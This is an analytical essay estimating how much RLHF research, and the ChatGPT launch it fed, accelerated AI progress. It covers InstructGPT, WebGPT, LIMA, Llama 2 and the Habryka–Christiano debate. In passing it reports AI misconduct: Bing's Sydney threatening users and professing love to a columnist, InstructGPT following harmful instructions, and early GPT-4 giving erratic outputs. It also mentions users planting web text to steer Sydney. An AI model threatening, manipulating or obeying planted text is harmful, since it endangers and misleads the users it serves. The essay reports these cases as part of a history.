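In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report a survey of about 125 researchers in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. The three work at AE Studio, a company with its own alignment programme, and recruited nearly all respondents through posts on the online forum LessWrong. Respondents rated statements about their work, including its side effects, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They generally disagreed that "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done" and that "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." However, they wrongly expected their colleagues to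 see the two kinds of work as incompatible.

These answers do not establish Berg and his colleagues' interpretation that researchers think alignment work is unlikely to add much to progress that is already very fast. The questions were about what researchers should do and whether two goals are compatible, not how much acceleration has occurred. A person who believed that RLHF had brought AI forward by two years could still disagree with both statements because they thought the benefits were worth it. Only about 40% of the sample had been involved in the field for two years or more, so most respondents had no first-hand knowledge of how the earlier techniques developed.

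### What a week is worth

An estimate in days or months is easier to picture if we know how much AI improves in that time. One measure of this improvement is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/3.6 in *t* months.

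A week is about 0.23 months, so a week of progress adds about 4.5% to the length of task a model can manage. For a model that can manage 27-hour tasks, that is a little over an hour. Christiano's few days would add 2% or 3%, a month would add 21%, and a year would multiply the length by ten.

Progress used to be slower. In an update to its method, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which is growth of 2.3% a week. The same head start can therefore correspond to a larger difference in ability now than when it began.

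The conversion also works in reverse, so an ablation's result can be expressed in months. If removing a technique shortened a model's time horizon by 20%, progress at the current pace would make up the difference in about 1.2 months, compared with about 2.3 months at the older pace. Like any one-time improvement, the technique's lead might not last.

The 4.5% figure is fairly stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would put a week's value between 4.1% and 5.0%. The horizons are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.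 If it had, the doubling time could change too.

However, a given percentage does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to compare how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon is also a poor measure of usability. A technique that made chatbots pleasant enough to attract millions of users might barely change the length of programming task the chatbots could complete.

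## Preference learning before ChatGPT, 2017 to 2022

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers had been training machines on human judgements for more than a decade, and most of the early work had nothing to do with safety. A small group at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom were worried about the dangers of advanced AI, made the method work with large neural networks and later with language models. How much the group sped up AI depends on how close others were to doing the same, and on how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improves a model beyond training it to imitate good answers.

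### How RLHF works

The best-known early version is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked four to nine model-generated answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to raise its scores.

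The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The gap between two scores is a prediction about which answer people will choose:

**chance that people prefer A to B = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]**

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one will win.

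Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people actually made. For each pair of answers, it tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

**loss = −log(chance the reward model gave to the answer people preferred)**

Suppose answer A scores one point higher than answer B. The loss is 0.31 if people preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B, in which case training lowers A's score and raises B's. Ranking nine answers produces 36 such pairs, which is many comparisons for the time it takes, although the pairs overlap and provide less information than 36 separate comparisons would.

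The reward model has seen only a limited range of answers, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. A language model trained only to raise its score could end up writing strange text that scores well and that people would dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

**R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)]**

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer. The model in training gives that answer with probability π, and the starting model gives it with probability π₀. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. Developers choose β. If β is too small, the text can become incoherent, and if it is too large, the model hardly changes.

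### From simulated robots to language models

Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI safe was to train it to favour actions that people rated highly. He expected simple versions to fail once the actions became too hard to judge, and he wanted to work on remedies. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it later. He worked on RLHF partly to overcome that objection.

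The first result came from a joint OpenAI and DeepMind project. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. People picked the better clip, and a neural network learned from their choices what to reward. The program learned most of the standard tasks with between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what it did. With about an hour of feedback, it learned to make a simulated robot do a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. The paper gives a safety motive for the work, linking the difficulty of writing good rewards to concern about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values.

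Christiano wanted to move on to language quickly. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT model, built a prototype with an older kind of language model, but it did not look promising enough to expand. Christiano had planned to finish a full version in the first half of 2018. By the end of that year he hoped to have a prototype of iterated amplification, a scheme in which AI assistants help people judge work they could not judge alone. By his own account, these plans were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving assembled a larger team, which had to build much of the software for training large language models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

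In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, in which they fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model could continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or vivid style, and raters preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising was less successful. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people, but they liked the article's first three sentences at least as much as the model's summaries. The researchers suspected that some raters were treating copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

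A year later, OpenAI had larger models and gave its raters more training. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two methods for the 6.7-billion-parameter models. The stated motive again included longer-term worries about AI that does not do what people want. Christiano thought this version of RLHF looked ready for use in products.

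Because of these delays, measuring the head start from the 2017 paper would exaggerate its effect on products. The basic method existed in 2017, but for two or three years the available language models were too weak, or too hard to train, for it to be much use on text. If an equivalent method had first appeared in 2019 instead, little of commercial value would have been lost. The team did, however, use the intervening years to build software and learn how to manage raters.

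### How close others came

Researchers without a safety motive had been working on preference learning since about 2011. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had an expert rank a machine's attempts at a task and used the rankings to estimate what the expert wanted. They wanted a method for problems such as swarm robotics, where even an expert can hardly write a reward function or demonstrate what the robots should do. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small test problems. TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed from 2009, also learned a reward function from a human trainer, on tasks that a machine could master fairly quickly.

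Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's. Akrour's experiments used small problems with at most four degrees of freedom and relied on features chosen by hand. The 2017 experiments used simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari programs with no hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues also asked people to compare short clips, where Akrour's experts had judged whole attempts, and so collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

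Christiano and colleagues call this increase in scale their key contribution and place it in a recent trend of adapting older ways of learning rewards to large neural networks. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of the field, also describes the work as an extension of earlier preference-based methods. The underlying methods were public and others were adapting related ones in similar ways, so it seems reasonable to guess that someone else would otherwise have done this work a year or two later.

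In language, other groups' work was closer to OpenAI's. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2018 translation system by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues that learned from human ratings, and a 2019 dialogue system by Natasha Jaques and colleagues that used people's implicit preferences in conversation. Another 2019 dialogue project learned rewards from people but used them for supervised training. The drift penalty also came from Jaques's work, which had begun with generating music, so OpenAI's safety researchers took an important part of their algorithm from people working on ordinary applications.

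The closest match, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), by Böhm, Gao and colleagues at universities in Germany and Israel, appeared in the same month as OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments. They found that scores from ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, hardly distinguished good summaries from mediocre ones. Instead, they trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, and got their best results with the same kind of pairwise loss that OpenAI used. They then used reinforcement learning to train summarising systems to score well on the reward model. In a small test with 20 articles, the version trained on the learned reward got the higher human rating for 75% of them, against 15% for the version trained on ROUGE.

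Böhm and colleagues state no safety motive, and their reference list does not include the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. This is consistent with independent discovery, though they could still have heard of the work. They had the core of RLHF for text: human judgements, a reward model and reinforcement learning. But they did not have a general-purpose language model to train with it. They used reinforcement learning only to teach small, specialised systems which sentences to pick out of an article, and in one system a separate component then reworded those sentences. These systems could not have followed arbitrary instructions, but Böhm and colleagues suggested trying the same idea on translation, sentence simplification and dialogue.

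The replacement lag for the core recipe on text was therefore close to zero by the method of four dates. It was longer for a system like InstructGPT, because someone with access to a very large language model also had to believe that the recipe was worth the engineering. The academic work doesn't show how long that would have taken.

### What InstructGPT gained from human feedback

With InstructGPT, OpenAI's alignment team extended the method from summaries to almost anything customers typed. More than half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, the figure fell to 71%. On tasks where answers were supposed to come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT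 was no less biased than GPT-3, and it usually followed instructions even when they were harmful.

The most famous result is that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The larger model had no fine-tuning, so the result measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes the result against Christiano's claim that supervised training would have worked about as well, and adds in brackets that the larger model had been "trained with supervised fine-tuning". He seems to have misread the chart he cites from the InstructGPT paper. The chart shows how often raters preferred each model to a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, but plain GPT-3 appears separately, and the sentence Ngo quotes is about plain GPT-3.

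The figure that bears on Christiano's claim is less well known. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT to the version with only supervised fine-tuning 73.4% of the time. Ngo could also have cited Stiennon and colleagues, whose small RLHF model did beat a larger supervised one, though the larger model was ten times the size rather than a hundred, and the only task was summarising.

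Chess ratings offer a rough way to divide the credit between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. On the chess scale, InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 300 points, and its 73.4% win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model to about 175. RLHF would then account for about 175 points of the lead over GPT-3, and supervised fine-tuning for the other 125. This division is imprecise. By the same arithmetic, adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt gained about 145 points, more than fine-tuning did, yet Ouyang and colleagues report that fine-tuning did better than prompting.

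The 73.4% also isn't quite the comparison a counterfactual estimate needs, because InstructGPT had rankings for 33,000 prompts on top of the 13,000 written answers. A company without RLHF could have used the ranking time to write more answers, which might have narrowed the gap. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because OpenAI chose which fine-tuned version to test with the help of the reward model, which a company without RLHF would not have had.

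Companies could also have used a cheaper substitute, though it worked less well. By 2021 other researchers had released FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and both models performed slightly worse than their own supervised model. Raters preferred InstructGPT to both nearly 80% of the time. The collections contained many questions with checkable answers, whereas customers mostly wanted help with writing.

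Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, shares Davidson and colleagues' doubt about the preference results and thinks InstructGPT probably overfitted to its raters, according to a footnote in Ngo's essay. Ouyang and colleagues partly checked for this by hiring raters who had supplied no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did, so the model had not just learned the tastes of particular individuals. But the new raters came from the same agencies, and paid raters may not want the same things as the customers who wrote the prompts.

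On standard tests of ability, RLHF did not help much and sometimes hurt. At first it made GPT-3 worse at reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training, in which it predicted the next word of ordinary text, into the reinforcement learning. The final model beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still did worse on reading comprehension and translation.

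OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 provides similar evidence for a much stronger model. On the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the version trained with RLHF averaged 74.0%. Multiple-choice exams barely test what RLHF mainly improves, such as keeping to the task or writing at a suitable length, but the scores are still good evidence that RLHF added almost nothing to what GPT-4 knew or could work out when prompted well.

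Christiano's "nearly as well" is therefore about right for ability but understates the gain in usability. Training the largest InstructGPT with RLHF took only about 1.6% as much compute as training GPT-3, though Davidson and colleagues list a smaller share. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was then a better investment than building larger models. They presented this as good news for safety, because companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves the product. It equally shows how a safety-motivated technique can speed up commercial progress.

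### Who adopted it

The table lists the main steps, including the first well-known uses by companies outside the original circle.

| Date | Organisation | What it trained on human judgements | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Atari players and simulated robots | Christiano, Leike and other safety-motivated researchers |
| September 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | Irving's team, with Christiano |
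| September 2019 | Universities in Germany and Israel | News summarisers | Language researchers with no stated safety motive |
| September 2020 | OpenAI | Reddit summarisers | Christiano's team |
| March 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT | The alignment team, under Ryan Lowe and Leike |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | A general chat assistant | Former OpenAI staff |
| September 2022 | DeepMind | Sparrow, a chatbot | Irving, formerly of OpenAI |
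| March 2023 | Baidu, in China | Ernie Bot | A commercial laboratory, after ChatGPT |
| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 | A commercial laboratory, after ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Google | Gemini | The merged Google DeepMind, drawing on Sparrow |

The three company systems from 2022 fit Ngo's point that the safety community was deeply involved. DeepMind is the clearest case of a researcher bringing a technique from one company to another. According to *What just happened?*, DeepMind paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2 because its leaders expected progress to come from other kinds of research. Irving arrived from OpenAI, argued for large language models, and in 2020 started work with Jack Rae on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the work on Sparrow. Hassabis later said of Sparrow, "I thought it wouldn't work because just using RL seemed too easy."

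That remark is evidence against a very short lag. DeepMind knew more about reinforcement learning than almost anyone and had co-written the 2017 paper, yet its head doubted that the method would produce a good chatbot. Google's research division had trained a capable chatbot, LaMDA, without RLHF by early 2022. Evidently, a strong laboratory tried supervised training and other fixes first.

Baidu adopted RLHF within about four months of ChatGPT's release, and Meta within about eight. These times measure how long copying took, so they don't put a limit on the lag, but they suggest that both companies had mainly lacked a reason to think RLHF was worth the trouble until a rival's product succeeded publicly. Without that success, they might have adopted RLHF more slowly or settled for supervised fine-tuning.

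### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Christiano's figure of a few days covers his work on both RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He guesses that this work put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not the top ten, and that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. He calls these wild guesses. The percentage is consistent with a few days, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

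Some of his reasons apply to safety research in general. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they are not trying to speed it up, and each extra person working on AI at the same time adds less than the one before. His other reasons are specific to RLHF. He thinks other people would have developed it once it mattered commercially, and that cruder methods could have fixed many of the obvious faults in language models in the meantime. He also argues that RLHF makes AI more useful without much increasing the abilities that would make it dangerous. He thinks critics have a better case against safety-motivated researchers for helping to train large language models than for developing RLHF.

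The history supports him on several points. The basic idea was older than his work, university researchers developed the core method for text at the same time as his colleagues, and RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores. His claim that others would have developed RLHF when it mattered is harder to assess. By 2022 chatbots were close to being commercial products, yet the companies using RLHF to build them still relied on his former colleagues and other safety researchers. His own work could therefore have accelerated capabilities only slightly, even if safety researchers as a group accelerated them much more.

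A few tenths of a percent is a plausible estimate of one researcher's direct contribution to the technology. That estimate would be too low if ChatGPT needed RLHF to succeed and the investment that followed sped up the whole field.

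## ChatGPT and the share of its effect due to human feedback

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recalls that it gained a million users in five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Microsoft and Google were soon racing to put chatbots into their search engines, and investors sought language-model companies to fund. It is hard to say how much of this was due to RLHF, because ChatGPT introduced most users to several new things at once. Its underlying model was stronger than the GPT-3 of 2020. OpenAI had also trained it on conversations and offered it free in a chat window, at a time when few people outside the field knew how good language models had become.

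### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, the browsing model that Schulman had presented as safety work. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate people who answered questions using a text-only web browser, then improved its answers with human feedback. The model had to collect references as it browsed, which made it easier for raters to check the facts. The best version wrote many answers to each question, and a reward model picked the one people would probably like most. This version did not use reinforcement learning.

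Jacob Hilton, one of the project's leaders, also hoped that it would make models more honest, and worried that they might otherwise try to trick their users. In the first half of 2022 he built a chat version, which he handed to Schulman when he left for the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation founded by Christiano. Ngo reports in *What just happened?* that a researcher from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

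Safety-motivated work therefore contributed to ChatGPT in two ways, through RLHF and through the project that became the product. An estimate of RLHF's share leaves out the second. But the move to chat also had an ordinary product rationale. Schulman explained in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people who ask questions want to ask follow-up questions, and that the model sometimes needs to ask what they meant.

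Schulman's team built the assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022. They soon found that it was good at helping with code and already contained so much knowledge that browsing added little. According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022), the fine-tuning followed the same steps as InstructGPT's but used new data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model, and the team mixed in the InstructGPT examples, rewritten as dialogues.

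The chat format may have improved the human feedback. Schulman told Patel that the older task, roughly "complete this text in a helpful way", had confused both the models and the labellers. Everyone has some idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so the labellers found chat easier to judge, and the model's behaviour became more consistent. If so, part of ChatGPT's quality came from combining the chat format with human feedback, and there is no correct way to divide that part between them.

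### A launch that almost didn't happen

OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT. After GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the staff lost interest in the weaker chatbot for a while. According to a Forbes article that Willison quotes, the company shelved it that autumn in favour of more specialised products, then revived it in November after those failed to catch on internally. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that 30 or 40 friends and relatives of the staff had tried it and liked it, but that nobody raved about it. The Verge (2024) reports that about a tenth of the testers used it every day, and that two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. On an OpenAI (2025) podcast, staff recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch and found only about five of the answers acceptable.

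ChatGPT's launch was uncertain and could easily have come later, though probably not by much. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4, according to Business Insider. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT.

The people who built ChatGPT mostly credit its success to ease of use. Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four of them for MIT Technology Review. Schulman said that the raw abilities of the models, as measured by standard benchmarks, "don't actually differ substantially". Leike said that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. But he also said that the team did not understand why ChatGPT had gone viral, so these explanations are partly guesses. Although developers were already familiar with the model, most of the public had never used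 anything like it.

Another possible reason Schulman gave Manke is that ChatGPT made things up slightly less often than earlier models and may have just passed a threshold. If so, RLHF could have had a large effect through a small improvement. Shortly before ChatGPT's launch, Meta had withdrawn its language model Galactica because it produced inaccurate information, and a less reliable ChatGPT might have been withdrawn too. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the model had learned to refuse many bad requests automatically from its training on human preferences, which mattered for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public.

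### Comparing models with and without RLHF

OpenAI sold developers two versions of GPT-3.5 in 2022 that come close to a controlled comparison. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained the earlier one, davinci-002, to imitate answers written by people and model-written answers that had scored highly, and used a reward model and reinforcement learning for davinci-003. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. OpenAI considered davinci-002 good enough to sell for most of the year.

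However, davinci-002 was also trained with human feedback. Raters scored model-written answers out of seven, and OpenAI used only those with full marks for training. The comparison therefore shows what reinforcement learning added to a simpler use of similar ratings, not how good a chatbot could have been without any such ratings. The rating scheme also came from OpenAI's work on following instructions, in which its safety researchers were heavily involved, so without them this simpler method might not have been available as early.

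Average quality may be the wrong measure too. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that small differences in accuracy on ordinary tests are little help in predicting how a product will perform when hostile users try to make it misbehave. A large company may care more about its chatbot's worst answers than its typical ones. Another commenter in the same discussion guessed that RLHF helped only modestly in producing good answers but more in avoiding bad ones.

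Just before ChatGPT, OpenAI released davinci-003, which was also trained with RLHF, so comparing the two models holds RLHF roughly constant. Schulman told Patel that putting a chat window on davinci-003 would have produced something "decently close" to ChatGPT. The older model was good at writing and poetry but worse than ChatGPT at getting facts right and knowing its own limits. Since both models had RLHF, ChatGPT's advantage on facts must have come from something else, most likely the conversational data. So if ChatGPT did pass a threshold of reliability, RLHF alone does not explain it.

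Versions of GPT-3.5 that could follow instructions had been available for months before ChatGPT without taking off. Developers could use them through a web page, though it was much less intuitive than a chat window. Davinci-003 caused no sensation either, but that is weaker evidence because ChatGPT overshadowed it within a couple of days. Not everyone thinks the chat window was the main difference. One person who had tried to hold conversations with davinci-002 found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out, though he admitted that he might have been prompting the older model badly.

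Other companies had chatbots before OpenAI did. Google's LaMDA was fluent in early 2022 without reinforcement learning, although Google filtered and ranked its replies using scores learned from human ratings. Schulman remembers LaMDA as a chatbot for fun, good at playing a character but not much use for tasks like reorganising a programmer's code. Google had not released it to the general public, so LaMDA doesn't show whether a chatbot of this kind would have caused a boom. Character.AI, founded by two of LaMDA's creators, opened a free chatbot service in September 2022. It became popular, but not on ChatGPT's scale, so offering a free chatbot was evidently not enough. However, its users mostly talked to invented characters, and the company did not publish its training methods, so the difference can't be attributed specifically to a lack of RLHF.

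#### Sydney

People commonly cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which often called itself Sydney, as an example of what happens without RLHF. In February 2023 it threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that Microsoft's approach was the best available alternative to RLHF and had produced an "economically unviable" product. Ngo cites Sydney for the same purpose in *What just happened?* and states as fact that it was not trained with RLHF.

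That was originally a guess by Branwen. OpenAI told Heaven that Microsoft had customised one of OpenAI's next-generation models for search, and that the model incorporated advances from ChatGPT. This leaves open whether human feedback played a part. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was GPT-4, so Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in its underlying model. Sydney could also read web pages, and some users planted text online to influence its answers.

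Schulman's recollections weaken the example further, because they indicate that a version of GPT-4 could behave strangely even after instruction-following training. He told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used everything the company had developed for instruction-following, which he describes as its main reinforcement learning effort at the time. Those versions were impressive but unreliable, and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs".

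Sydney may also have been a poor example of supervised training. One commenter noted that it repeated itself heavily, which neither davinci-002 nor LaMDA did, and concluded that Microsoft had trained it badly. Habryka was sceptical and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, it would still fail far worse than ChatGPT. Microsoft's immediate remedy was to limit conversations to five exchanges, and it kept the product on the market despite its serious faults. This counts against the view that a good product was impossible without RLHF.

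#### How good can supervised training get?

In May 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta and several universities published *LIMA*, a test of supervised training without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in its original training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to use.

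*LIMA* supports Christiano's view that imitation can produce a good assistant, but it doesn't test what OpenAI could have done in 2022. The underlying models were different, so some of LIMA's lead over davinci-003 may have had nothing to do with fine-tuning. The researchers also chose their examples after ChatGPT had shown what a good assistant sounded like. And they concede that their model was less robust than commercial ones, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could easily produce a weak answer. Habryka and Branwen were worried about this weakness.

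Meta's experience with its Llama 2 chatbot, published two months later, suggests the opposite. Many on the team at first preferred supervised examples, but they came to regard reinforcement learning as highly effective, especially for its cost. After they had collected about 27,000 written examples, the model's answers were often as good as those written by people, so the team put more effort into having people compare the model's answers. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, and a model that only imitates their writing doesn't benefit from that ability.

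Schulman's estimate falls between these results. Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought they could have come "pretty close" if the service had offered GPT-3.5, though it would have taken real effort. A single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. They would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers and trained it on the results. His answer suggests that the lack of RLHF would have added some months to OpenAI's work rather than stopped it. However, the process he described still depends on people correcting what the model writes, which is human feedback in a broader sense.

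### Habryka against Christiano

The most detailed argument about the size of ChatGPT's effect took place in early 2023, in the comments on Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF. Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he called the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

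Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was significantly more capable than GPT-3, and that RLHF made a modest difference compared with the chat format and easy access. He argued that people had not noticed how far language models had come until ChatGPT suddenly made it obvious, and that training it on good example dialogues instead of using RLHF would have had "very similar" effects. He thought the public would have noticed eventually anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

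They also disagreed about who else would have used RLHF. Habryka said that OpenAI took a year and a half to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT (it took almost two and a half), and that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF in that time except Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI. Christiano answered that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman too had safety motives. He thought Schulman might even have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this, saying that Schulman wanted to make useful things.

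Habryka also thought people had defended RLHF research inconsistently before ChatGPT. By his account, they said that a lack of RLHF could not be holding back commercial products, since capability researchers would already have been working on it, but also that their own work mattered because it might not happen otherwise. Christiano replied that the work had been worth doing even though others would eventually have done it, because doing it earlier let safety researchers start on the next problem sooner.

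#### Where the $10 billion came from

When Christiano asked for the assumptions behind the $10 billion, Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion. He thought this total could easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that amount to be responsible for $10 billion, which he found reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

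Christiano had objected that giving this much credit to every important event, including OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and Microsoft's willingness to invest, would explain the variation in investment many times over. He later conceded that the objection was too strong. Independent influences partly cancel one another, so the squares of their effects add up to the square of the typical variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

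Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was willing to count the $10 billion as a 2% to 5% increase. He thought a lasting increase might bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer, and a single-year increase less than a week. If progress were proportional to spending, the single-year increase would bring it 1 to 2.6 weeks closer, but Christiano allowed for diminishing returns. He estimated 1 to 4 weeks for the entire ChatGPT launch, including effects other than investment.

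Habryka started from similar numbers but estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly into building general AI, and guessed that this made it three to five times as effective as the average AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's range is higher because he thought the launch might have made competition much fiercer and expected the initial investment to attract more. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading that it was the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

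| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Investment added by ChatGPT | $10 billion | Willing to accept this, if AI investment totals $200–500 billion |
| Value of that money for building powerful AI | 3 to 5 times the average | No extra multiplier |
| Without the launch | Less investment and a weaker race | Public attention arrives by GPT-4 at the latest |
| Without RLHF | At least half of the effect disappears | The effect is very similar |
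| Acceleration from the whole launch | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |

Habryka attributed "at least half" of the launch's effect to RLHF, so his range implies 4 to 8 weeks or more from RLHF alone. Christiano gave no percentage, but if RLHF was responsible for a tenth of the effect, his range would imply between less than a day and about three days. On those numbers, the two men disagree about RLHF by a much larger factor than about the launch as a whole. The comparisons between models are meant to estimate RLHF's share, which matters more than the dollar figure. They suggest that going without RLHF would more likely have meant a weaker product and months of extra work than no boom, so half looks high.

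### The money that followed

Habryka's total for 2023 was reasonably accurate. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* puts corporate investment in AI that year at $189 billion, including acquisitions. About $96 billion of that was private investment in AI companies, close to his guess of roughly $100 billion for new companies. These figures exclude internal spending by firms like Google, which he had estimated at $100–400 billion. The top of that range was too high, since Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $150 billion on all buildings and equipment in 2023, including warehouses.

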